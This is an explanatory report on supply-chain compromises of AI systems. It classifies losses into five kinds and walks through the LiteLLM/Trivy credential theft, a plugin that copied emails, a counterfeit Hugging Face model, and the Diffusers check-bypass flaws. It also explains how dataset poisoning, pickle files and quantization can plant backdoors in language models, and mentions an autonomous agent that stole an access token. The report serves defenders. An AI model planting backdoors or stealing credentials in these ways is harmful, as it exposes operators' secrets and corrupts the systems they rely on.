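# Losses from compromised AI components, and how model provenance helps prove control

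## AI dependencies, how they are compromised, and how the losses are classified

An AI dependency is a component that an AI system relies on but that the system's operator did not make. Dependencies include model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), datasets, software libraries, plugins, and models that an outside provider runs on its own servers. Almost all organisations that build AI systems use them. The AI supply chain is the network of components, makers and delivery channels behind a system.

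A compromise is an unauthorised change to a dependency, or a takeover of the dependency or its delivery channel. The operator then suffers losses through a part that somebody else made, often without any break-in on the operator's own premises. These may be losses of confidentiality (passwords leak), integrity (a model gives wrong answers), availability (a service stops), safety (a person is harmed) or auditability (the operator cannot show which model was running last month). Telling them apart requires some knowledge of the parts and how attackers compromise them.

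### The parts of an ordinary assistant

A company might build an AI assistant that answers staff questions about contracts and drafts emails to suppliers. The company's engineers download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may copy, from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The weights come with two smaller files, a tokenizer and a chat template. The tokenizer cuts text into the units the model processes, and the chat template arranges the company's instructions and the employee's message in the format the model was built for. The engineers then split the company's contracts into passages, use a separate embedding model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, and store the lists in a searchable retrieval index. They add a routing library, which forwards simple requests to the downloaded model and harder ones to a larger model at an outside provider. An email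 plugin from a public catalogue lets the assistant send what it drafts.

An employee asks the company's AI assistant to reply to a supplier whose delivery is late. The embedding model turns the request into numbers, and the index returns the contract passages whose numbers are closest. The routing library picks a language model. The template combines the instructions, passages and request into one input, the model writes the reply, and the plugin sends it. All of this relies on serving software, a container image (a ready-made bundle of system files and libraries) and drivers for the graphics processors. The company wrote almost none of these components, and a fault in any of them can affect the reply the supplier receives.

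Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured how much software such a product can depend on. They listed the roles that an AI system needs filled, from data collection to serving, and had a language model suggest open-source projects for each. They kept the 48 projects that a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, confirmed were used in production. Those projects declare 4,664 packages as dependencies. Counting the dependencies of those packages as well, the total came to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Only 82.6 million of those lines belong to the 48 projects themselves, so engineers who select the projects also bring in nearly four times as much code that they did not select.

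The stack is a composite, and the assistant above would need only part of it. In other ways, the count of 11,508 is too low. The researchers did not trace the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components, and they left out components that load only at run time, such as graphics drivers. They also counted only software, which excludes weights files and datasets. The count is best read as the rough size of a full industrial pipeline. Where the code sits may matter more than the total. About 51 million of the 82.6 million lines are in the shared layer of containers, build systems and monitoring tools, and a compromise there can reach data preparation, training and serving at once.

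Some components also work only with specific others. A retrieval index works only with the embedding model used to build it. An adapter, a small file of extra weights that suits a model to one task, works only with the exact base model it was trained on. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no installer checks either match. If engineers update the embedding model but forget to rebuild the index, the system retrieves worse passages and shows no error message.

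Other inventories group these dependencies differently. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), an industry document, divides them into data, infrastructure, models and applications. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act through tools, adds prompt templates and the services that evaluate or filter a model's output. It also notes that all these parts can come from separate providers with separate update schedules. A company's assistant may therefore change within days even though nobody at the company modified it.

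*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines trust as "accepted dependence", and adds that the acceptance may be explicit, unthinking or even unwilling. With 11,508 packages, operators have to accept most of their dependence unthinkingly.

### Four routes to a compromise

An attacker can poison the material a model learns from long before the company downloads anything. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes one method. The publisher of a very large dataset may distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content. An attacker buys some of the listed domains and puts new content at the old addresses, and everyone who later downloads the dataset receives that content. Nicholas Carlini and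 colleagues, cited by Cesarano and Monperrus, showed that poisoning a web-scale dataset in practice could cost as little as $60. An attacker may do this to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the assistant, the trigger might be a particular phrase in a contract.

Attackers also target finished model files. Many of these use pickle, a Python format for saving objects, and a pickle file can run any code its author chose as soon as somebody loads it. In early 2024 researchers found roughly a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, and *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) notes that people were still finding models there in early 2025 that exploited the same weakness. Whether the uploader altered somebody else's model or wrote a malicious file from scratch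 makes little difference to the company that loads it. Attackers can also change a model's weights instead of its code. The paper describes research in which quantization, a routine step that stores weights at lower precision so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, triggers the hidden behaviour. A company that tests only the full-precision file can therefore miss that behaviour in the compressed file it deploys.

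Attackers may prefer to take over the source of a trusted file. LiteLLM is a routing library of the kind the assistant uses. Early in 2026, attackers exploited a compromised dependency in the automated pipeline that builds and publishes LiteLLM, and put out a release that sent them users' cloud credentials and server keys. The release had the right name and came from the right source. Cesarano and Monperrus add that an attacker who controls a pipeline can use it to issue malicious files with valid signatures, because the legitimate build system produced them. An attacker with a stolen publishing password can get much the same result with less work.

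A related attack needs no stolen access. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The machine-learning framework PyTorch already used a library of that name for its nightly test versions and hosted it on its own index. The standard Python installer gave PyPI priority, so users who asked for PyTorch's library got the attacker's instead. Smith and Ingram report that the attacker's package collected usernames, environment variables and files from home directories. The attacker compromised the delivery channel and left PyTorch's own file intact.

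The remaining route starts with a component that was safe when the company approved it. Suppose the company reviewed its email plugin and found nothing wrong. Months later the maintainer, or someone who has bought the project, ships an update that copies every message to an outside address. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* lists poisoned tool updates and trojaned plugins among the compromises that start upstream and affect an agent's behaviour. The plugin already has permission to read and send mail, so the attacker needs no further access and employees see no new request for consent. Even if the attacker is the plugin's legitimate publisher, the change is unauthorised from the operator's side, because the company's approval to send mail did not cover copying messages to outsiders.

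These routes can overlap, as when an attacker uses a hijacked account to publish an altered weights file. Other schemes use finer categories. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) sorts 22 threat types into four groups. Its groups for hostile file formats, manipulated models and compromised distribution include much of what is described above. The fourth group, operational and runtime threats, concerns how a compromise causes practical damage once the component runs, which is better treated as a question about losses.

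### What does not count as a compromise

A vulnerability only makes a compromise possible. Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system, so there is no compromise until the external fault occurs. The publishing pipeline behind TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, had a vulnerability. Security researchers found misconfigurations that would have let an attacker issue malicious releases, according to Smith and Ingram. LiteLLM suffered a compromise, because attackers did issue a malicious release.

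Defects can also arise without malice, as when annotators mislabel data, developers write bugs, or engineers forget to rebuild an index. Avižienis and colleagues call these nonmalicious faults, a category that includes both slips and deliberate decisions that turn out badly. Sources differ on whether such faults count as security problems. Vassilev and colleagues exclude design flaws that cause failures without an adversary. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of the security problems that developers report on community platforms, includes both adversarial and accidental conditions. The narrower definition suits questions of responsibility, because an operator deals differently with an intruder than with a supplier who made a mistake.

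Losses can also come from a change that the component's owner authorised but the customer did not. Cesarano and Monperrus mention a benchmark on which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading hosted model, fell from 84% to 51% accuracy at identifying prime numbers over three months, while customers had no way to return to the earlier version. A company whose product depended on that skill suffered a loss even though nobody had broken in, and its remedy lay in its contract with the provider.

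A tampered index, a stale index and a changed hosted model can all look the same to a user, who sees only that the answers get worse. To find the cause, an investigator needs records of what the components were and where they came from.

### Records of where a component came from

Provenance is evidence of where a component came from, who made it and how. Google Cloud defines it more strictly, as "a tamper-proof record of an artifact's origins and modifications". Much of the available evidence does not meet that definition. A study of Hugging Face cited by Cesarano and Monperrus found that provenance information there was widely incomplete and rarely signed.

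Lineage is the part of provenance that links a component to what it was made from, such as a base model and training data, and to what others made from it, such as versions they trained further. A model can have several parents, each with its own lineage, because developers can merge models by averaging their weights.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. Hashes help defend against the purchased domains described above. If the dataset's publisher posts a hash next to each item's address, the downloader can recompute the hash from the downloaded file and reject swapped content when the two don't match. A hash does not show who posted it, so a publisher can add a signature, which is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key vouched for a particular file.

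An attestation is a signed statement about how a component was made, such as which training process and inputs produced a model. Two runs of the same training procedure give different weights, so an outsider normally cannot check the statement by repeating the training and comparing hashes.

An AI bill of materials is a structured inventory of the models, data and software in a system. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposal for how organisations should govern AI systems and their identities, recommends including the model's architecture, training data sources, fine-tuning history, software components and their versions, and a record of modifications. The company assistant's inventory would also have to name the embedding model that matches the index, or it would not show the mismatch described earlier.

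### The older classifications

Computer security has long classified losses as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability, often called the CIA triad. Avižienis and colleagues define confidentiality as the absence of unauthorised disclosure of information, integrity as the absence of improper alterations to a system, and availability as its readiness for correct service. These properties correspond to three aims they attribute to people who introduce malicious faults, which are to read secrets, to modify the system improperly and to halt the service. All three kinds of loss can occur in the assistant. An attacker who copies the contracts causes a confidentiality loss, one who plants a backdoor in the weights causes an integrity loss, and one who crashes the serving software causes an availability loss.

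In 1998 the security researcher Donn Parker argued that the three headings of confidentiality, integrity and availability were too few. His scheme keeps them and adds possession or control, authenticity, and utility. His usual example of lost possession is the theft of a sealed envelope containing a bank card and its code. While the envelope stays sealed, nobody has learned the code, but the owner has lost control of both. The modern equivalent is the theft of a copy of an encrypted weights file. Authenticity means that a thing is what it purports to be. The false torchtriton package would pass a narrow test of integrity, because nobody had altered it since its author wrote it, but would fail a test of authenticity. Utility is lost when information is intact and accessible but unusable, such as an encrypted checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) whose owner has lost the key.

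Parker's additions draw attention to cases that a hasty reader of the triad would miss, but for AI dependencies two of them fit within the triad fairly easily. Installing a counterfeit library is an integrity loss because it changes the system without authority, and a checkpoint that nobody can decrypt is unavailable for an operator's purposes. Possession is harder to fit within the triad. The envelope case belongs to none of the five categories until somebody opens the envelope, and the related idea of control, the authority and practical ability to choose, change or withdraw a component, helps more to determine who answers for a loss than to classify it. All six of Parker's elements are properties of information, so none of them covers a person whom a compromised system injures.

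Avižienis and colleagues come from a different tradition, the engineering of fault-tolerant machines, and treat a system as something that delivers a service to users in a physical world. Their attributes of dependability are availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Security combines availability and integrity with confidentiality. They define safety as the "absence of catastrophic consequences on the user(s) and the environment", and reserve "catastrophic" for failures whose harm exceeds the benefit of normal service by orders of magnitude. The five-part scheme has a lower threshold and counts harm to people, property or the environment as a safety loss even when it is not catastrophic. Reliability and maintainability do not need separate headings here because interruptions of service already count under availability, and ease of repair describes a system more than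 a loss.

In the NIST catalogue, Vassilev and colleagues list three attacker objectives for predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast): availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. They explain that their field has tended to use "privacy" where traditional security uses "confidentiality", because the term has to cover both secrets about the model, such as its weights, and personal data that its outputs may expose. For generative AI they add misuse enablement, in which an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's use. If a poisoned dependency removes those restrictions, the operator has suffered an integrity loss, because somebody has changed the model's behaviour without authority. If a user then gets dangerous help from the model and hurts someone with it, there is also a safety loss.

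An attacker's objective can be a poor guide to the resulting losses, because an attack can cause harm the attacker did not intend. An attacker who wants only credentials may write clumsy code that crashes every server it reaches, causing the operator to lose availability.

### Why safety and auditability get their own categories

One could reasonably object to adding safety and auditability to the triad. A compromised dependency harms people only through something else, such as an altered model, a service outage or a leaked address. On this view, safety is a consequence of the triad and belongs in the account of how serious the loss was. Auditability also seems to rest on the triad. Avižienis and colleagues come close to saying this when they treat accountability as a secondary attribute, defined as the availability and integrity of the identity of the person who performed an operation. The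 existing headings would then already cover missing or falsified logs.

Safety losses need their own category, even though they result from losses the triad already covers. The same backdoor can be in a model that recommends films and in one that sorts emergency calls, and recording both incidents only as "integrity loss" treats them as equal. Safety is also measured differently. Avižienis and colleagues suggest judging availability failures by the length of the outage, integrity failures by the extent of the corruption and the ability to recover from it, and safety failures by the possibility of danger to human lives. Data on corrupted files cannot measure that danger. They also observe that availability and safety can conflict. A hospital that suspects its triage model is compromised may switch it off, losing availability to prevent a safety loss, and a scheme without a safety category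 cannot easily describe what the hospital gained. Finally, the people harmed are often not users of the system, while the triad describes the interests of its owners and users.

Auditability reduces less clearly to integrity and availability. The reduction works well for records that somebody altered or deleted, but badly for records that nobody made. If the company never logged which version of the plugin sent which message, there was no log to tamper with or take offline. Calling the missing record "unavailable" would stretch the word beyond readiness for correct service. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes two features of AI supply chains that hinder audits even when nobody attacks a log: components blend into one another, so an auditor cannot easily inspect them separately, and components and configurations can change while the system runs.

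Even so, auditability differs in kind from the other four. It concerns what anyone can show about an incident, including whether the other losses occurred. A strictly logical scheme could put it on a separate axis without losing anything. Keeping it on the list is useful in practice because a response team that works through only three headings will close the case once the secrets are safe, the files are clean and the service is back. If a customer asks six months later which model read its contract in March, the company will have no answer that the customer has reason to accept.

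### Five test questions

Each category corresponds to a question an investigator can ask about the facts of an incident. The table lists these questions beside the nearest terms in the older schemes.

| Loss | Test question | Nearest earlier terms |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Did someone learn information that they had no authority to have? | Confidentiality in the triad; "privacy" in Vassilev and colleagues |
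| Integrity | Did someone alter a component, its data or its behaviour without authority? | Integrity in all four schemes; Parker's authenticity; much of misuse enablement |
| Availability | Did authorised users go without a component or service when they needed it? | Availability in all four schemes; Parker's utility |
| Safety | Did people, property or the environment come to harm? | Safety in Avižienis and colleagues, with a higher threshold |
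| Auditability | Has the organisation lost the ability to establish, to an outsider's satisfaction, what ran, where it came from and what it did? | Accountability, a secondary attribute in Avižienis and colleagues |

The questions sort losses, and the answer to several of them can be "yes" for a single attack. Vassilev and colleagues had the same difficulty when they sorted attacks by objective. They had to list some techniques more than once, such as backdoor poisoning, which they put under both integrity and privacy.

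The hostile update to the email plugin described earlier causes several kinds of loss. It changes what the plugin does, which is an integrity loss, and sends supplier correspondence to a stranger, which is a confidentiality loss. When the company discovers this, it disables the plugin for three days, which is an availability loss. One of the messages stuck in the queue was a warning to a warehouse about a faulty gas valve, so if someone gets hurt because it never arrived, there is a safety loss too. There is also an auditability loss, because the logs record the plugin's name but not its version, and the catalogue has since deleted the old releases. The company therefore can't tell its insurer how many messages went out under the hostile version, or how large the confidentiality loss was.

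An investigator learns little from establishing only that an incident affected integrity. A compromise is by definition an unauthorised change or a takeover, so almost every incident affects integrity. The exceptions are takeovers in which the intruder only reads data. For example, an intruder who copies customers' stored conversations from a hosted model provider's systems causes a confidentiality loss but alters nothing the customers rely on.

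How a loss is classified depends on the victim as much as on the attack. Two companies could install the same malicious LiteLLM release on the same morning and suffer different losses. If one ran it on a server that held the keys to its cloud accounts, it would have to assume that the attackers had those keys. If the other ran it on an isolated test machine with no credentials or internet access, and wiped the machine that afternoon, it would suffer only an integrity loss from having an altered library for a few hours.

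## Confidentiality losses

A confidentiality loss occurs when someone learns information that they had no authority to have. With AI dependencies, the information may be a password, a customer's contract, the text of an employee's request or the weights of an unreleased model. Breach reports tend to describe all such information as "exposed", which can refer to any of three stages:

- The secret was reachable. An unauthorised person or program had the access needed to read it.
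- Somebody read it, either in person or through a program that opened it for them.
- It left the system. A copy went somewhere the owner does not control.

Each stage needs its own evidence. Permissions and configuration files show what was reachable, access logs may show what somebody read, and network records or a copy found elsewhere show what left. Reachability alone does not meet the definition, although it is often all an investigator can prove. A person who reads a password on a screen has learned it, so there is a loss even if no file moves. But if malware copies the password into memory and crashes before sending it anywhere, the attacker has learned nothing.

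In March 2026, the maintainers of the routing library LiteLLM reported a logging fault that may never have got past the first stage. Some custom guardrails (checks on what goes into or comes out of a model) caused the library to write users' API keys to its logs in plain text (LiteLLM, 2026). Administrators who could open the spending logs could see the keys, as could anyone with access to the monitoring system. The maintainers listed the duration as unknown and did not report that anyone had read the keys. If an administrator had read a colleague's key, that would have been a confidentiality loss, even if nothing left the company.

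### How attackers reached LiteLLM

A week after that fault, attackers published two malicious versions of the same library. The attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub project in late February and took a privileged access token. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, replaced its credentials on 1 March but left some access open. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub component to malicious code and to publish a malicious release of the scanner.

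LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. According to the maintainers' account in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the pipeline installed Trivy without specifying a version, and all its steps shared one environment that permanently held the credentials for publishing releases. The maintainers believe that a compromised copy of Trivy read those credentials during a scan. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the Python community's official advisory, also traces the uploads to a token exposed through Trivy.

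Boost Security, in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, challenged part of this account. Its researchers checked the pipeline's logs and found that every run they sampled between 19 and 24 March had installed a clean version of Trivy, 0.69.3. They also found no use of the hijacked GitHub component in LiteLLM's workflows. The sample could have missed a compromised run, but the exact moment of the theft remains unconfirmed. The evidence about who did it is stronger. Snyk, in *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, reported that the malware in the LiteLLM releases contained the same encryption key as the malware in Trivy and in KICS, another scanner.

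### What the two releases collected

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026 and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. In 1.82.7, the malware was in the file that runs LiteLLM as a server. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* concluded that it ran only when a program loaded that part of the library, so many developers who installed this version would not have been affected. Version 1.82.8 added a file called litellm_init.pth. Python processes .pth files whenever it starts, so the malware ran with any Python program in the same environment, even if that program didn't use LiteLLM.

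Both versions searched for the same kinds of material:

- keys for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts
- SSH keys, which let their holder log in to servers
- database passwords and the contents of .env files, where developers often keep an application's secrets
- access tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines
- cryptocurrency wallets and the history of commands typed on the machine

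The Hacker News (2026) adds that the malware read the environment variables that usually hold OpenAI and Anthropic API keys. If it found a Kubernetes token, it also tried to read every secret in the cluster and to install itself on every machine there. It then encrypted the data it had collected and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.

The attackers have since targeted more kinds of data. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026) records that this version also took browser passwords and the configuration folders of AI coding tools such as Cursor and Claude.

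### The crash that exposed the attack

Version 1.82.8 had a bug. The malware started a second Python process to do its work, but that process also read litellm_init.pth at startup and launched a third, and so on without end. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) gives a timeline of the effect on one engineer's laptop. At 10:58, six minutes after the upload, a code editor plugin that depended on LiteLLM downloaded the new version. By 11:09, some 11,000 processes had frozen the laptop, and the engineer forced it to restart.

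He investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which at first told him the strange processes were not malware and probably came from Claude Code itself. They found the malicious file at 11:40. At 11:58 he downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI into an isolated container, confirmed it contained the same file, and emailed PyPI's security team.

Even with a record this detailed, the last stage can be hard to establish, as it was for the laptop. The malware could reach the SSH keys, cloud credentials and .env files. It had been running for several minutes and had tried to install a permanent copy of itself, but the restart interrupted the installation and left an empty file. Nobody could tell whether the malware had sent its bundle before the laptop froze, so the advice was to assume that the credentials had been stolen and replace them all. Because the malware encrypted the bundle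 before sending it, a recording of the laptop's network traffic could have shown that data left but not which secrets it contained. FutureSearch's first public account, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), described the damage to the company as minimal and said that no user data had leaked.

### How long the releases were available

PyPI quarantined the releases to block further downloads, but sources disagree about when. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39, which would put the quarantine near 11:19. FutureSearch's later analysis gives 46 minutes. NHS England's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert to British health organisations, gives 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload.

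The two short figures cannot be right, because FutureSearch's own engineer downloaded the malicious file from PyPI at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload. The best figure comes from PyPI, which carried out the quarantine. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the first malware report 1 hour 19 minutes after upload and the quarantine 2 hours 32 minutes after upload. PyPI does not say which of the two uploads it counted from. Counting from the first, at 10:39, puts the first report at 11:58, which matches the time of the engineer's email, and the quarantine at about 13:11. Counting from the second puts the quarantine at 13:24. The NHS time is therefore somewhat late but much closer than LiteLLM's, and about two and a half hours is the figure to use.

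The difference matters to anyone checking whether they installed a bad version. LiteLLM sensibly advises treating any installation up to 16:00 that day as suspect. But by default, the scanning scripts on the same page search only build jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44. A company that ran them unchanged could miss a server that installed the malware at 13:00.

The maintainers and PyPI had deleted both versions by 16:00, and PyPI had lifted the quarantine by 20:15. The maintainers paused new releases while they reviewed their build and publishing process and checked earlier releases for tampering. They resumed on 30 March with version 1.83.0, released through a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments. The credentials that the attackers had already copied would still work until their owners replaced them.

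### Downloads, captured files and confirmed victims

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions before the quarantine. FutureSearch's lower count of 46,996 covers only the 46-minute window it assumed, so the figures are compatible. Downloads were high because many installations use the newest version by default, including an estimated 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations, according to PyPI. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, 88% of which would have allowed a malicious version. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because its dependencies were pinned to exact versions.

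Download counts don't show how many victims there were. An automated build server may install the same package many times a day, and the engineer who confirmed the attack downloaded it at least once himself. Some copies of 1.82.7 would never have run their malware. But one download onto a server that publishes a company's software could expose every credential the company uses to publish it.

In August 2026 the security firm CloudSEK published an index of about 434,000 files that it believed the attackers had captured, and linked them to more than 2,500 organisations. These files are evidence of the third stage, since copies had left somebody's systems. They don't show that anyone used the contents, and The Hacker News stressed that the totals "are not a victim count". Some entries may contain no secrets. SOCRadar listed Volkswagen's entry as having 2,242 pipeline runs and zero secrets. Another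 organisation's 3,459 secrets came from six files, which suggests that a few very long printouts of settings can inflate a total.

Most of this collection started with the compromised Trivy scanner, although several reports credited all of it to LiteLLM. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026), for example, attributed 118,829 of the files to 2,488 corporate domains and described them as the product of the LiteLLM package. SOCRadar examined 2,188 organisations in the data and found that 2,085 of them (95%) first appeared before 24 March, when no malicious LiteLLM release existed yet. The earliest record dates from 19 March, eighteen minutes after the attackers built their malicious version of Trivy. The other 103 organisations first appeared on the day of the LiteLLM attack. Organisations from the earlier group may also have lost more secrets through LiteLLM later.

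The Hacker News lists three organisations with confirmed harm from the wider campaign. Two of them trace it to Trivy. Attackers got into the code repositories of Checkmarx, the company behind KICS, and took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account. Only Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI companies, traces its breach to LiteLLM. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reports that Mercor confirmed a breach that "may have exposed" company and user data. The extortion group Lapsus$ had already claimed to have Mercor's data, and it released a sample of what it said were Mercor's internal messages and support tickets. If the sample is genuine, Mercor did suffer a confidentiality loss, but SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* notes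 that nobody had established how Lapsus$ got the data or how it related to TeamPCP's attack on LiteLLM.

### Why AI middleware holds so many secrets

LiteLLM is middleware, software that sits between an application and the services it uses. It lets one application call models from many providers, so it needs a working key for each. In the company assistant described earlier, the routing library would hold the key to the outside provider's model. If the engineers ran everything in one environment, as people often do with a first version, the same process could also read the password for the contract index and the token that lets the email plugin send mail. A date-formatting library running there could read those secrets too, but a model gateway needs some of them to work, and companies tend to put it close to the rest.

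Build servers also hold many secrets, because they have to fetch private code, publish packages and deploy to the cloud. The captured files come mainly from these servers. SOCRadar found login tokens from 1,001 organisations, private keys from 481, Amazon cloud keys from 321 and OpenAI keys from 157. AI keys were a fairly small part of what was captured, but most of the data came through Trivy, so these figures are weak evidence of what attackers would find on a server that runs an AI gateway.

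A stolen credential can expose systems that never installed the compromised component. An attacker who copies a database password from a developer's laptop can log in to the database from anywhere, and a search of the database server for LiteLLM would find nothing. The attack on LiteLLM probably worked the same way, if its maintainers are right that the attackers published the compromised version with a token stolen through another compromised tool. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use stolen publishing keys to compromise more packages, which then collect more keys.

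After such an attack, investigators therefore need to know which secrets each affected machine could reach. Removing the package stops further collection, but only replacing those secrets and disabling the old ones ends the attacker's access. On 2 July the FBI warned that criminals would probably use credentials from the campaign long after the theft. TechRadar reported that the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys in August and found that they still worked, although the organisation they belonged to insisted that it had replaced them.

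### A leaking plugin and a counterfeit model

The hostile email plugin in the earlier example had a real counterpart in the postmark-mcp package, which let AI agents send email through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Lotfi and Karim (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, report that the package behaved correctly for fifteen releases. Then, in September 2025, a new release added one line of code that copied every outgoing email to an attacker. They repeat a claim that it reached hundreds of organisations, but this is an estimate of reach, not a count of confirmed victims.

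Users had already allowed the plugin to read their mail, so only the third stage was unauthorised. A security tool that watches for programs opening password files would have missed the leak, as would one that blocks internet access for programs that have no reason to use it. To catch the leak, somebody would have had to compare each message's recipients with those the user chose, or read the new line of code before installing it.

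The remedy is also weaker than it was for LiteLLM, because a company can cancel a stolen key but can't make a stolen email about a pending redundancy or a customer's illness confidential again. The people discussed in the emails also lose confidentiality, though they may never have heard of the plugin.

In the third case, the attacker uploaded a new repository instead of changing a component that people already used. The repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, appeared on Hugging Face in May 2026. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. Users who followed its instructions ran a script that installed a program to steal browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and login tokens for chat services. The program also stole session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to a website. With a stolen cookie, an attacker can often enter an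 account without the password or the second login step, so victims had to end their open sessions as well as change their passwords.

Infosecurity Magazine, citing the security firm HiddenLayer, reported that the repository had over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged that these figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the repository look trustworthy. The repository's download count was twice that of the malicious LiteLLM releases, but it may have had far fewer victims. Genuine downloaders also had to run the script before they lost anything, whereas the malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.8 ran when a Python program started. The attackers had a reason to inflate the count because users treat popularity as a sign of safety, so the figure is a poor measure of harm.

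### Encrypted weights that nobody opens

Suppose an attacker copies an encrypted file of model weights from a company's storage but does not have the key and never opens the file. The file has left the system and nobody has read it, so the third stage has happened without the second. Parker would call this a loss of possession without a loss of confidentiality, like the theft of his sealed envelope. The weights also remain confidential under the definition used here, because nobody has learned them. The thief may still have learned the model's rough size from the size of the file, which is a minor confidentiality loss if the company had kept the model's size secret.

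The comparison with the envelope is imperfect. The envelope's owner no longer has the bank card, while the company still has its weights and may not notice that anyone copied them. It has lost only exclusive possession of the file. A thief can also tear open an envelope at any time, but needs the key to open the file.

When a criminal holds an encrypted copy of a company's model weights, the sensible course is to record that the file was stolen, that there is no sign anyone has read it, and that the finding of no confidentiality loss depends on the key staying secret. If the key leaks a year later, the thief can read the weights that day without another break-in. The company can't prevent this by re-encrypting its own copy with a new key, because the old key still opens the stolen one.

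The investigator then needs to find out where the key was. SOCRadar lists tokens for HashiCorp Vault, which stores companies' secrets, among the things at risk in the LiteLLM attack. If the process that could read the encrypted weights could also read their key, the company should assume the attacker has both. If the key was in a separate system that the attacker never reached, the company can reasonably treat the weights as unread.

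Without encryption, the company would have almost no way to show that the thief never read the weights, because it would see no change when the thief opened the copied file. An investigator would have to presume that the thief had read them and count the theft as a confidentiality loss.

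## Integrity losses

An integrity loss comes from an unauthorised change. With a model, three different things can be intact or broken:

- The file is intact if it has the same bytes as the file its maker published.
- The process is intact if the maker produced the model as claimed, from the data, base model and code they named.
- The behaviour is intact if the model acts as its operator intends, including on rare inputs.

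### How each can fail alone

Suppose the company with the AI assistant downloads a contract-reading model from a mirror site whose owner has added an unrelated program to the end of the file. The maker did train the model as described, and the model can still answer as it always did because some loading programs ignore anything after the weights. The company can detect the change to the file by comparing its hash with the one the maker published.

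Only the process fails if the maker claims to have trained the model solely on licensed contracts but actually used contracts that a competitor's customers had uploaded in confidence. Testing the file or the model would not expose the false claim, because the file matches the published hash and the model reads contracts well. This is an integrity loss, just as installing a counterfeit library would be, because the company approved one component and received another.

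Behaviour fails alone only when an honest maker unknowingly produces a compromised model. For example, the maker may train the model on a public dataset, as it says, without knowing that an attacker bought some of the listed domains and put poisoned text there. The hash matches and the maker's account is true, but the model contains a backdoor. Whether the tampering also counts as a process failure depends on how much the maker claimed. If it named only the dataset, its claim holds. If it also published a hash for every page as first collected for the dataset, the claim is false, and anyone with the pages can show that.

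Companies most often confuse file integrity with behavioural integrity, because hashes are easy to check. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a matching hash shows only that a file is identical to the expected one. If the attacker supplied both the file and the hash, they will match.

### Checking one version and loading another

A check on a file also covers only the version checked. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for loading image-generation models, has a safeguard meant to stop a model repository from running its own code unless the user agrees. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes how the security firm Zafran got around it in 2026, because the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another.

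One of the flaws, CVE-2026-45804, arose because the library fetched a repository in two requests about 0.3 seconds apart. If an attacker changed the configuration between them, the library ran code it had never checked. The attack worked only on a user's first download, but an attacker who controlled a popular repository could make the change briefly, undo it, and still catch some users by chance. In CVE-2026-44827, the check and the loader looked for custom code in different ways, so a repository could pass the check and run its code anyway. CVE-2026-44513 covers three more variants, one of which skipped the check for models loaded from a local copy.

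The flaws scored 7.5 to 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and the library has about seven million downloads a month. Hugging Face fixed them on 1 May, in version 0.38.0, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Under the earlier definitions, they were vulnerabilities, not compromises. They also show why a company should download a model once, then check and load that same copy.

### How training creates a backdoor

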